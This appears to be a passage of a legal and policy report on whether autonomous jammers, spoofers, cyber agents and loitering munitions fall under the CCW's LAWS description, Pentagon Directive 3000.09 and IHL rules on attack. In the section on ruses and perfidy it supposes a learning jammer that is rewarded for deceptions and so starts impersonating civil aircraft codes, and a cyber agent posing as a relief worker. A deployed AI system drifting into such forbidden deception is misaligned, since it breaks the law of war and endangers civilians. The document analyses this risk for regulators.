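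System A is easy to classify except under China's wording. A munition like the Harpy is designed to destroy radars, and any deaths among their crews are incidental. China's proposal would therefore probably have excluded one of the oldest and best-known autonomous weapons. The Chair's capability test would cover it because it carries a warhead.

System B identifies and selects radars by itself, but it is less clear whether it contains a weapon or "engages" anything. American military doctrine suggests that it does, because it treats electronic attack, which includes both jammers and anti-radar missiles, as a form of fires, the category that also includes artillery. UNIDIR's 2023 study suggests that it does not, because it treated weapons as means of delivering lethal force. If paragraph 25 requires lethal force, this disagreement hardly matters, since a jamming signal neither kills nor injures.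 If it requires only force, someone will have to decide whether radio energy is force.

A jammer can count as a component of a LAWS under almost any of these wordings if it works with a weapon. During the August debate the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together", and Pakistan accepted this on the understanding that it covers components spread across separate units. Suppose common software directs System B, the jammer, to blind a radar and System A to destroy it. The two machines then operate together to engage a target with lethal force, which makes the jammer a component of a LAWS. The same jammer probably wouldn't be one if it flew alone. Australia said that the text was not meant to capture systems that only supply a LAWS with information, but a jammer does more than that.

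System C is harder to place because its false positions can destroy whatever follows them, for example by making a drone fly into the ground. When delegates complained that "lethal force" had no definition, the Chair borrowed one from criminal law. It covers weapons, physical force and other actions if a reasonable person would expect them to kill or badly injure someone. Broadcasting false navigation signals next to a busy airport might well be such an action, but paragraph 25 concerns what a system does to the target it has selected, and the airliner would be a bystander. Russia's delegate offered its wording as a restriction, but it may be the widest one here, because a fatal crash can be a consequence of a signal that carries almost no force.

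System D could be excluded before the question of force arises. Its operators named one air-defence network, which closely resembles the Chair's "particular formation". But the agent itself chooses which machines in the network to break into, so a lawyer could also describe the network as a category within which the system chooses. The Chair's explanation does not settle this. An order to disable any air defences in a region would name a category, so the exception would not apply. The exception does not depend on lethality, since it would also exclude System A if its crew assigned it one particular radar.

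The claim that rules based on lethality leave these systems out is therefore roughly right for systems B and D, but lethality is only part of the reason. If states struck "lethal" from the paragraph and from the group's mandate, System B would still have to be a weapon and engage its target, perhaps with force, to be covered. Brazil's proposal is the best evidence for this, since it removed "lethal" and still excluded jammers.

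### Rules that begin with an attack

Including a jammer in paragraph 25 would also have a limited effect, because most of the prohibitions come from IHL, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Under the December draft, states may not direct attacks at civilians or use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering, or whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". An attack under IHL is an act of violence, which jamming and hacking may or may not be. If two states are in a stand-off but have not started fighting, which is also when unintended escalation could do the most harm, these prohibitions don't apply to a jammer on the border, however broadly the drafters describe a LAWS.

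A few of the softer measures would suit jammers well. Under the December draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure they can deactivate the system in time. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". This last measure nearly describes an adaptive jammer, although the jammer's maker would presumably argue that a new waveform changes the technique but not the mission.

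Türkiye put a similar reading on record before the adoption. It understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Air forces use the term "self-protection" for, among other things, the jammers and decoys that defend an aircraft, but Türkiye's delegate did not say whether she meant these.

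The final text also covers less than the December draft. On 3 September, the Chair removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate said covered manufacturing and other issues, according to a United Nations transcript. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

### Why the ICRC concentrates on people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. This definition does not mention death, but it depends on the word "force", so, as with the Swiss proposal, it is unclear exactly which systems it covers.

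The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, called paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC's main complaint was about later rules. It wanted to ban any LAWS that a person's presence can trigger and restrict all others to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

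The ICRC gives three reasons for singling out systems that target people. First, it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a system would not pose a significant risk of breaking IHL, because it may strike civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Second, police and security forces might use the same weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Third, the weapons may spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists. Targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, carries less risk because their status doesn't change with their use, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes.

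These are good reasons if the aim is to protect people from unlawful attack. By that standard, System A, which hunts radars, is among the more acceptable autonomous weapons, and System B would presumably cause even less concern, apart from its effect on civilian receivers. Someone worried about escalation would rank them differently, because an early-warning radar, though a military objective by nature, is one of the worst things a machine could disable by mistake during a crisis between nuclear powers. A state could fully follow both of the ICRC's proposals and still field a system that makes this mistake.

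Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of campaign groups, also favours a broad description in *Box I* (2025), a statement it delivered to the group in September 2025. Its treaty proposals likewise deal with machines that apply force based on sensor readings, and would ban those that target people. A broad scope in this debate means more kinds of armed machine, including those aimed at objects. The campaign has not made jammers or malware a priority.

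### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September, where Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted the report to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control. Türkiye had already declared that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

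Two proposals for a treaty had been made by the end of October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

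The conference opened on 16 November and ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. According to the legal news service Jurist, it gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument on LAWS. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a point that Schialer's word "protocol" would have settled in advance.

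The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Because the 128 members decide by consensus, opposition from such states was enough to block a treaty mandate. On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

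None of these disputes was about jammers or cyber agents, but the new mandate lets states raise them. Subparagraph C of the December draft allows for "potential modification" of the description and mentions one kind of change, the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A government that wanted to include non-kinetic systems would need the consent of China, which tried to limit the text to machines built to kill, and of Brazil, which tried to keep non-kinetic systems out.

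## Do national policies and political declarations on military AI cover them?

The American rules on autonomous weapons start from a wider scope than most of the wordings proposed in Geneva. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It can therefore cover a weapon that could never kill anyone, and when it excludes a system entirely, it does so for reasons other than lethality. The directive is an internal order that binds only the Pentagon's own staff.

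Paragraph 1.1.b of the directive excludes seven categories. Four are mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that a person steers by hand. The other three are "cyberspace capabilities", "unarmed platforms" and systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive refers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary defines it as one or more weapons plus the equipment and people needed to use them, without defining "weapon".

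A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive distinguishes a specific group from a general class of targets much as the Chair in Geneva did.

### Senior review and the weapons that skip it

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, these are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. The officials verify, among other things, that:

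- commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the system completes an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- before fielding, tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

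None of these checks covers how an opponent would interpret the system's actions. They test whether the system does what the commander intends, so they might prevent accidental escalation but would miss inadvertent escalation, in which the system does what the commander wanted. The Joint Staff's strategy and plans directorate has a seat on the working group that supports the reviewers, and its representative could raise the problem, but the directive doesn't require anyone to do so.

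Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The first three are semi-autonomous weapons and two kinds of operator-supervised defensive system, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The fourth, in 1.2.d(4), is any autonomous weapon that applies "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Lethality therefore affects how much scrutiny a weapon gets, but not whether the directive applies to it.

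An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its design must leave room for human judgment. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Lawyers must review it, and its users must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Acquisition officials must document why the exemption applies. Commanders may not use the weapon outside the exempt role without specific approval.

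For a jammer that learns, the testing rules could be the harder ones to meet. Changes made after the initial operational tests require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers can't retest an aircraft each time it tries a new waveform in flight, so they would presumably have to approve the learning process itself, along with fixed limits on power, frequency and area.

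### The four systems under the directive

System A, the loitering munition, needs the full senior review because it selects its targets from a general class of radars. It would be exempt only if it were limited to attacking particular radars that an operator had selected.

Whether the directive applies to System B, the jamming aircraft, depends on whether a jammer is a weapon. If it is, the aircraft is armed and the directive applies, but 1.2.d(4) exempts it from senior review as long as it attacks only equipment. If it isn't, the aircraft is an unarmed platform and not a weapon system, and the directive excludes it on both grounds. The three officials don't have to review the aircraft in either case, but the directive's rules on testing, legal review and documentation apply only if a jammer is a weapon.

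The first reading is stronger. In the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the same exemption covered non-lethal, non-kinetic force "such as some forms of electronic attack". The drafters evidently thought that at least some jammers apply force and count as autonomous weapons, since otherwise they would not have needed an exemption. A 2011 Air Force instruction on legal reviews also supports this reading. Its definition of weapons included devices designed to incapacitate equipment temporarily, which fairly describes jamming.

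The 2023 version dropped the example without explanation. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two texts and found the central definition of an autonomous weapon system essentially unchanged, so the removal may have been only an editorial change. The old wording did not specify which forms of electronic attack it meant, and the Pentagon does not publish its decisions. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for "any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the matter.

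If System C, the ground-based spoofer, counts as a weapon, it probably qualifies for two exemptions. It misleads drones and missiles, which are equipment, and if an operator can step in and stop it, it is also a local defence of an installation. The exemptions depend on the intended target, so they would still apply if an airliner picked up the same false signal. System C would therefore skip the officials' check on risks to non-targets, although it may well have the most non-targets within range of the four systems. A cautious official could object that a signal able to bring down an aircraft is not "non-lethal", and the text does not settle that question.

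System D, the cyber agent, is outside the directive whatever it attacks and however much damage it does.

Systems A, B and D could all blind the same air-defence network. System A would need two rounds of senior approval and System B a documented exemption, but this directive would require nothing for System D.

### Why the directive leaves out cyber

The directive gives no reason for the cyber exemption, which dates from 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original, gave one in his book *Army of None* (2018). He and his colleagues expected any policy on autonomy to have a hard time getting through the bureaucracy, and including cyber operations would have involved so many more offices that the effort would probably have failed. The exemption did not mean they thought autonomous cyber weapons were unimportant.

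That was a reasonable tactic for a first policy, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the exemption in 2023, when the department had a decade of experience with the directive and was rewriting it anyway. The exemption may now be slightly broader, since the rewrite changed "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" to "cyberspace capabilities".

The United States had separate rules for cyber operations. A month before the first directive, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", including loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy. This test addresses the risk of escalation much more directly than anything in Directive 3000.09. In 2018 President Trump replaced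 the order with a classified memorandum that gave the Pentagon more freedom to act without White House approval. It is not publicly known whether the current rules treat an autonomous agent differently from a human operator.

Recent criticism of the directive has mostly concerned software that helps another weapon to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds no clear place in the definitions for "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions. System D needs no other weapon, so the Pentagon could accept both criticisms without changing the cyber exemption.

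### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It contains no instruction about non-lethal force or the cyber exemption.

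No revised directive was public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is the latest that people outside government can read. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a single command for its drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline for revising the directive or revised it without publishing it.

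A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress has also required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and written notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. A jammer would probably appear in neither the reports nor the notices, because it isn't lethal and a weapon exempt from senior review doesn't need a waiver.

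The debate in Congress has concentrated on armed systems. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke such incidents. His warning concerns spoofing as a threat to American weapons. The directive likewise lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons.

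According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the review process into law. The draft would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would also be useful for jammers if it covered them. But if Congress also wrote the exemptions into law, the Pentagon could no longer remove them on its own.

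### Declarations with a wider scope

Policies on military AI in general cover more of these systems than policies on weapons do. The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, apply to combat and non-combat uses throughout the department, so they would cover even System D. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. Britain's policy of 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also sets principles for AI across defence. It adds a stricter condition for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which must have "context-appropriate human involvement". An adaptive jammer falls under the general principles, and may also fall under the stricter condition if Britain regards jamming as an attack.

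The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration covers all military AI, from weapons and decision support to payroll, and has no exception for cyber operations or electronic warfare. Governments that endorse it commit to having senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", testing systems throughout their lives and building in safeguards such as the ability to switch them off. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides which applications count as high-consequence.

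Within a few weeks, the United States excluded cyber systems from a directive that binds its own officials and promoted a declaration that covers them. The two are compatible because the declaration requires much less. A government could satisfy it with a secret internal review of its cyber agents, and other governments would have no way to check.

The declaration was launched at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits deal with military AI in general, and their documents are not binding. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*, but China did not. The blueprint comes closest to covering autonomous jamming, deception and cyber systems, because it lists cyber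 operations and electronic warfare, alongside weapons, among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention. It also recognises that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The UN General Assembly has wider membership but has asked for less. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstentions, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Jammers and cyber agents fall within that request because they are not lethal autonomous weapons.

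The successor resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, set up informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and informal exchanges cannot adopt rules. Delegates can discuss an autonomous jammer there without first showing that it is a weapon or uses force.

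## When does international law treat jamming, deception or hacking as an attack?

Three legal thresholds matter for a jammer or a cyber agent, and two of them have the word "attack" in their names.

- Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. A state that does so breaks the law, but its victim does not always gain the right to reply with force.
- Article 51 of the Charter lets a state defend itself by force if an "armed attack" occurs. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved this term for the gravest uses of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough.
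- Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an IHL treaty of 1977, defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The definition matters only during an armed conflict, when it determines which targeting rules a commander must follow.

The law professor Michael Schmitt distinguished an "attack" under IHL from an "armed attack" under the UN Charter in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* (2012). Confusing them is risky because a broad reading of the IHL term gives civilians more protection in a war that is already under way, while a broad reading of the Charter term gives more states a lawful reason to start using force.

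### Force, and what lies below it

The final report of the UN's working group on cyber security (OEWG, 2025) records that UN members agree the Charter applies to cyber operations. They also largely agree on the clearest cases of force. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* gives the examples of a cyber operation that causes a train collision or opens a dam above a populated area, which counts as force because a missile could have done the same.

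Operations that cause harm without physical damage are harder to classify. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, from an online legal handbook run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a power cut that inconveniences many households and costs money but damages nothing. The scenario's main legal question is whether this is a use of force. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force.

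Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of radio communications among measures "not involving the use of armed force", which makes it hard to call ordinary jamming an armed attack. But its drafters were thinking of sanctions that the Security Council could order, so the article doesn't settle whether one state may blind another's early-warning radar.

An operation that falls short of force can still be unlawful. The rule of non-intervention prohibits coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. Jamming might break this rule if it is meant to make a government change its policy, but probably not if it is meant to hide a troop movement. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, states have not agreed on when a remote cyber operation violates sovereignty, except where the effects are severely destructive. Britain denies that sovereignty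 is a separate rule that such an operation can break. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, which must prevent harmful interference only so far as possible.

Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga's 2021 volume, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, examines whether autonomy changes any of this. Schmitt has written on sovereignty and intervention in autonomous cyber operations and found few problems peculiar to them. Intent is difficult, though, because most experts think that intervention requires an intent to coerce, and a cyber agent may pressure a government that its operators never meant to pressure.

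### What the label changes in war

If an operation during an armed conflict is an attack, the commander must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The commander must also choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

When an operation falls short of an attack, a commander must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, and hospitals keep their special protection. Lawyers disagree about what else applies. In the UNIDIR study *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (2026), Biggio and Kastelic write that these operations, too, may be directed only against military objectives, with exceptions such as espionage. Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, write in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War,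 2024) that armed forces are sometimes allowed to jam civilian equipment. They call the limits of constant care "debatable".

A military air-defence network is a lawful target whether or not disabling it counts as an attack. This classification mainly determines whether the commander must weigh the harm to other people who depend on the same signals or machines.

Whether an operation counts as an attack also affects what an autonomous system has to check. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target continues until someone or something has identified the actual object. If people choose only a category, such as "enemy radars", they can't fully meet that duty when they switch the system on. System B, the uncrewed jammer, would therefore have to distinguish a military radar from one that also guides airliners, but only if its jamming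 is an attack. Sari, however, assumes that autonomous weapons engage targets "with kinetic force". UNIDIR asked in a 2017 paper how cyber operations relate to autonomous weapons, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, discusses both LAWS and software that autonomously targets networks.

### Is a disabled system a damaged one?

CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote it, and it binds no state. It defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) kept this definition as Rule 92.

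The experts judged whether an operation is an attack by its consequences. Chemical weapons release little or no kinetic force, yet everyone accepts that using them is an attack, so "violence" must include violent effects. Those effects may occur far from the hacked computer. If hackers open a dam, the flood downstream counts as a violent effect even though the control system still works.

The experts could not agree on what "damage" means when a machine stops working but nothing has broken. Their answers depended on what it takes to get it working again:

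1. If engineers must replace physical parts, most of the experts saw damage.
2. If reinstalling the operating system is enough, that majority split.
3. If the owner only has to restore data, just a few experts still saw damage.

They also considered a nationwide email blackout that leaves the underlying system intact. Most thought the law did not yet treat this as an attack, however disruptive it was.

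The ICRC goes further than most of the experts and considers any operation designed to disable a computer or network an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber. One of its arguments is that Additional Protocol I defines military objectives partly by whether their "neutralization" offers a military advantage, which suggests that the drafters had more than destruction in mind.

Most states have taken no position. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published views on cyber operations. They classify 12 as accepting some form of the wider reading and six as requiring physical harm. The other six leave the matter open.

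Israel makes the fullest case that an attack requires physical damage. Its position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, is that the law has required such damage ever since "attack" became a legal term, and that this is why nobody has regarded economic sanctions or certain types of electronic warfare as attacks. Loss of function counts only if it is expected to lead to physical damage, as when hackers cut the power to a military airfield and an aircraft is expected to crash. Denmark also requires injury, death or physical damage, including foreseeable secondary effects.

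Ireland objects, in effect, that under this view an operation that makes a civilian electricity, banking or communications network useless might escape the main rules that protect civilians. Germany doesn't require physical damage either. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a system as an attack, whether "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", and includes ransomware. France also counts temporary effects, but only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network.

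The count of 12 to six is a rough guide at best, because several governments are harder to place. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic put it on the narrow side, while CCDCOE puts it on the wide side. The United States lists kinetic and non-kinetic effects among the factors to consider but doesn't say how much weight either carries.

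The camps also disagree less than they first appear to. Denmark, New Zealand and the United States all take foreseeable indirect harm into account. If an operation against a power grid would foreseeably cut off a hospital's power and kill patients in intensive care, it is an attack on either reading. The camps disagree about outages that hurt nobody, which include most of what a military cyber agent would be asked to do to an air-defence network.

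### Why jamming is hard to place

Lawyers have usually said that jamming is not an attack. Lawless and Nasu give the standard reason, which is that jamming has temporary effects and destroys nothing. France uses jamming as its benchmark for what is not an attack, comparing the flooding of a propaganda website with traffic to the "conventional jamming" of radio and television broadcasts.

The wider reading of "attack" is hard to reconcile with this tradition. If disabling a radar for an hour with malware is an attack because the radar no longer does its job, it seems odd that disabling it for an hour with noise is not. France's test avoids this problem because it depends on whether action is needed to restore the system, and a jammed radar recovers by itself when the transmitter stops. Costa Rica's wording does not avoid it, although it was written for cyber operations and Costa Rica may not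 have had jammers in mind. France's test is harder to apply to an adaptive jammer. If the radar's crew can see again only by changing frequency, and the jammer follows them each time, they are arguably taking action to restore the system. However, France's own examples of such action are repairs and reinstallations.

Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, argues in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) that jamming a weapon in flight can itself be an attack. In Nijs's example, State Beta sends satellite-guided drones against State Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams their navigation, and one of them hits a block of flats, killing civilians. Nijs concludes that Beta did not violate the principle of distinction, because it aimed at a military objective. Alpha's jamming, however, was an attack on the drones, because Alpha could expect some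 of them to crash. The civilian deaths therefore count as incidental harm, which Alpha had to weigh beforehand. Alpha may also have had to consider other defences, such as guns or lasers, if these were available and safer for the people living nearby.

William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, disagrees about this kind of "parrying". He argues that a defender who only deflects a weapon, without controlling where it lands, is redirecting the enemy's violence rather than committing its own. Nijs objects that the definition of attack depends on foreseeable harm and does not require control over the point of impact. Nijs's reading fits the Tallinn definition better. Boothby's has practical appeal, though, because a defender with seconds to act can hardly calculate where each drone will fall.

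If System C, the ground-based spoofer, merely confuses incoming drones, Boothby would say that it isn't attacking anything, but if its software picks a place and steers the drones there, both lawyers would call that an attack. The attack would be unlawful if the place were a civilian building. A spoofer that steers drones therefore comes under stricter rules than one that only confuses them, and its operators need to know which it is doing.

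### Ruses, perfidy and machines that learn to deceive

Deceiving the enemy is generally lawful. CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare* lists decoys, dummy equipment, camouflage and feigned activity among accepted ruses. An expert manual on air and missile warfare adds false electronic signals, as long as they do not imitate distress calls or protected codes. A false radar echo that makes one aircraft look like ten is therefore an ordinary ruse. But a ruse must still obey the other rules, so calling a false navigation signal a ruse does not excuse harm to an airliner.

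Perfidy, a narrower kind of deception, means persuading an enemy that the law protects someone, or obliges him to protect someone, with the intent to betray that trust. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and other protective signals, even if no one is hurt.

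A system that selects its own deceptions could move from lawful tricks to forbidden ones. Suppose System B can transmit many kinds of signal, including the identification codes of civil aircraft. Air-defence crews hold their fire when they see such a code, so System B records a success and uses the code more often. Nobody instructed it to impersonate an airliner, but its reward is the same whether a trick is lawful or forbidden.

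If the false code only helps the jammer survive, Article 37 probably does not apply, because no one has died or been captured. If System A, the loitering munition, follows behind it and kills the radar crew, the argument that this is perfidy is much stronger. Perfidy still requires intent, which lawyers would have to look for in the people who built or deployed the machine. A commander who had seen the behaviour in earlier flights and did nothing to stop it would be in a weaker legal position than one who did not expect it.

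The simplest remedy is to make the system unable to transmit the forbidden signals. That is feasible for a jammer but harder for System D, the cyber agent, which writes its own messages and could try to get into a network by posing as a relief worker. The law on such deception is also less settled. The Tallinn experts disagreed on whether faking an email address at the Red Cross's internet domain counts as misusing a protective sign.

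### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The wording does not mention lethality, and "method" includes tactics as well as equipment. As written, the rule therefore covers more jamming and hacking than any proposal under discussion in Geneva.

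More than 170 states are bound by the protocol, but according to Buchan, fewer than 20 were known to carry out weapons reviews as of 2019. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review weapons. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy.

Some of the national definitions of a weapon collected in the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) are clearly broad enough to cover a jammer. Germany's covers objects designed to reduce an enemy's "attack or defence capabilities", and Germany also reviews means of warfare that are not weapons but directly influence such capabilities. Belgium includes non-lethal weapons designed to disable equipment. The Netherlands reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight. These countries keep most review results within government, so it is unclear whether they have reviewed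 a jammer.

There is more evidence on cyber tools. The US Air Force's 2011 instruction on legal reviews covered cyber capabilities as well as weapons, and Austria says that states must review new cyber weapons, means and methods. But *Easier Said than Done* (2014), which draws on the experience of military lawyers, concludes that treating all cyber techniques as weapons is impractical. Most of the experts behind Tallinn Manual 2.0 thought that advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review.

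The dispute over whether loss of function counts as an attack could also affect which cyber tools count as means of warfare. Tallinn Manual 2.0 defines cyber means of warfare as tools for conducting a cyber attack, so a tool that only disables a network may not qualify if disabling is not an attack. Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller later argued that cyber capabilities can be methods of warfare but are never weapons or means of warfare. Fidler describes this view as a challenge to the manual. The view may change little for a party to the protocol, which must review methods too. It could matter more in the United States, where the Pentagon's policy requires reviews of weapons.

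*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to experience with cyber weapons for guidance on when a system that learns needs a new legal review. Germany reviews weapons again after significant modification, but an adaptive jammer modifies itself in flight. Lawyers, like the Pentagon's testers, would therefore have to approve its limits in advance, including the signals it must never send. Nijs suggests that reviews should also check whether a guided weapon can withstand known forms of jamming.

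### The four systems with and without deaths

In the first version of this test, nobody is hurt. System A destroys an unstaffed radar. System B blinds another for an hour, and System C leads a drone in circles until its owner recalls it. System D shuts down an air-defence network until the defenders reinstall the software.

In the second version, people die, and a reasonable commander would have expected the deaths. System A kills the radar's crew. System B jams a radar that also serves civil air traffic, and two aircraft collide. System C sends a false signal that an airliner follows into a hillside. System D's code spreads to a hospital's power supply, and intensive-care patients die.

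The IHL columns assume that an armed conflict is already under way.

| System | Nobody hurt: IHL | Nobody hurt: UN Charter | Deaths: IHL | Deaths: UN Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loitering munition | attack | use of force | attack | probably armed attack |
| B: jammer | usually not an attack | probably below force | probably attack | use of force, perhaps armed attack |
| C: spoofer | probably not an attack | probably below force | probably attack | use of force, perhaps armed attack |
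| D: cyber agent | disputed | disputed | attack | use of force, perhaps armed attack |

The answer for systems B and C is "probably" because Lawless and Nasu consider it debatable whether jamming is an attack when a collision is foreseeable but unintended. There is more agreement about hacking. In *Wired warfare 3.0* (2019), Schmitt reports broad consensus that tampering with air-traffic data is an attack if it risks a crash. There is no good reason to treat a false radio signal differently if it has the same result.

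The hospital case raises a legal problem beyond the deaths, because medical units have their own protection. The ICRC thinks this protection prohibits intentionally disrupting their ability to communicate for medical purposes. Lawless and Nasu point out that a hospital's transmissions look like anyone else's, so a jammer may have no way to recognise and avoid them.

Whether a system's action counts as an attack can also depend on context. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation that disables a target's defences before a bombing raid as part of the attack. By the same logic, System B's hour of noise, harmless on its own, becomes part of an attack if System A follows it.

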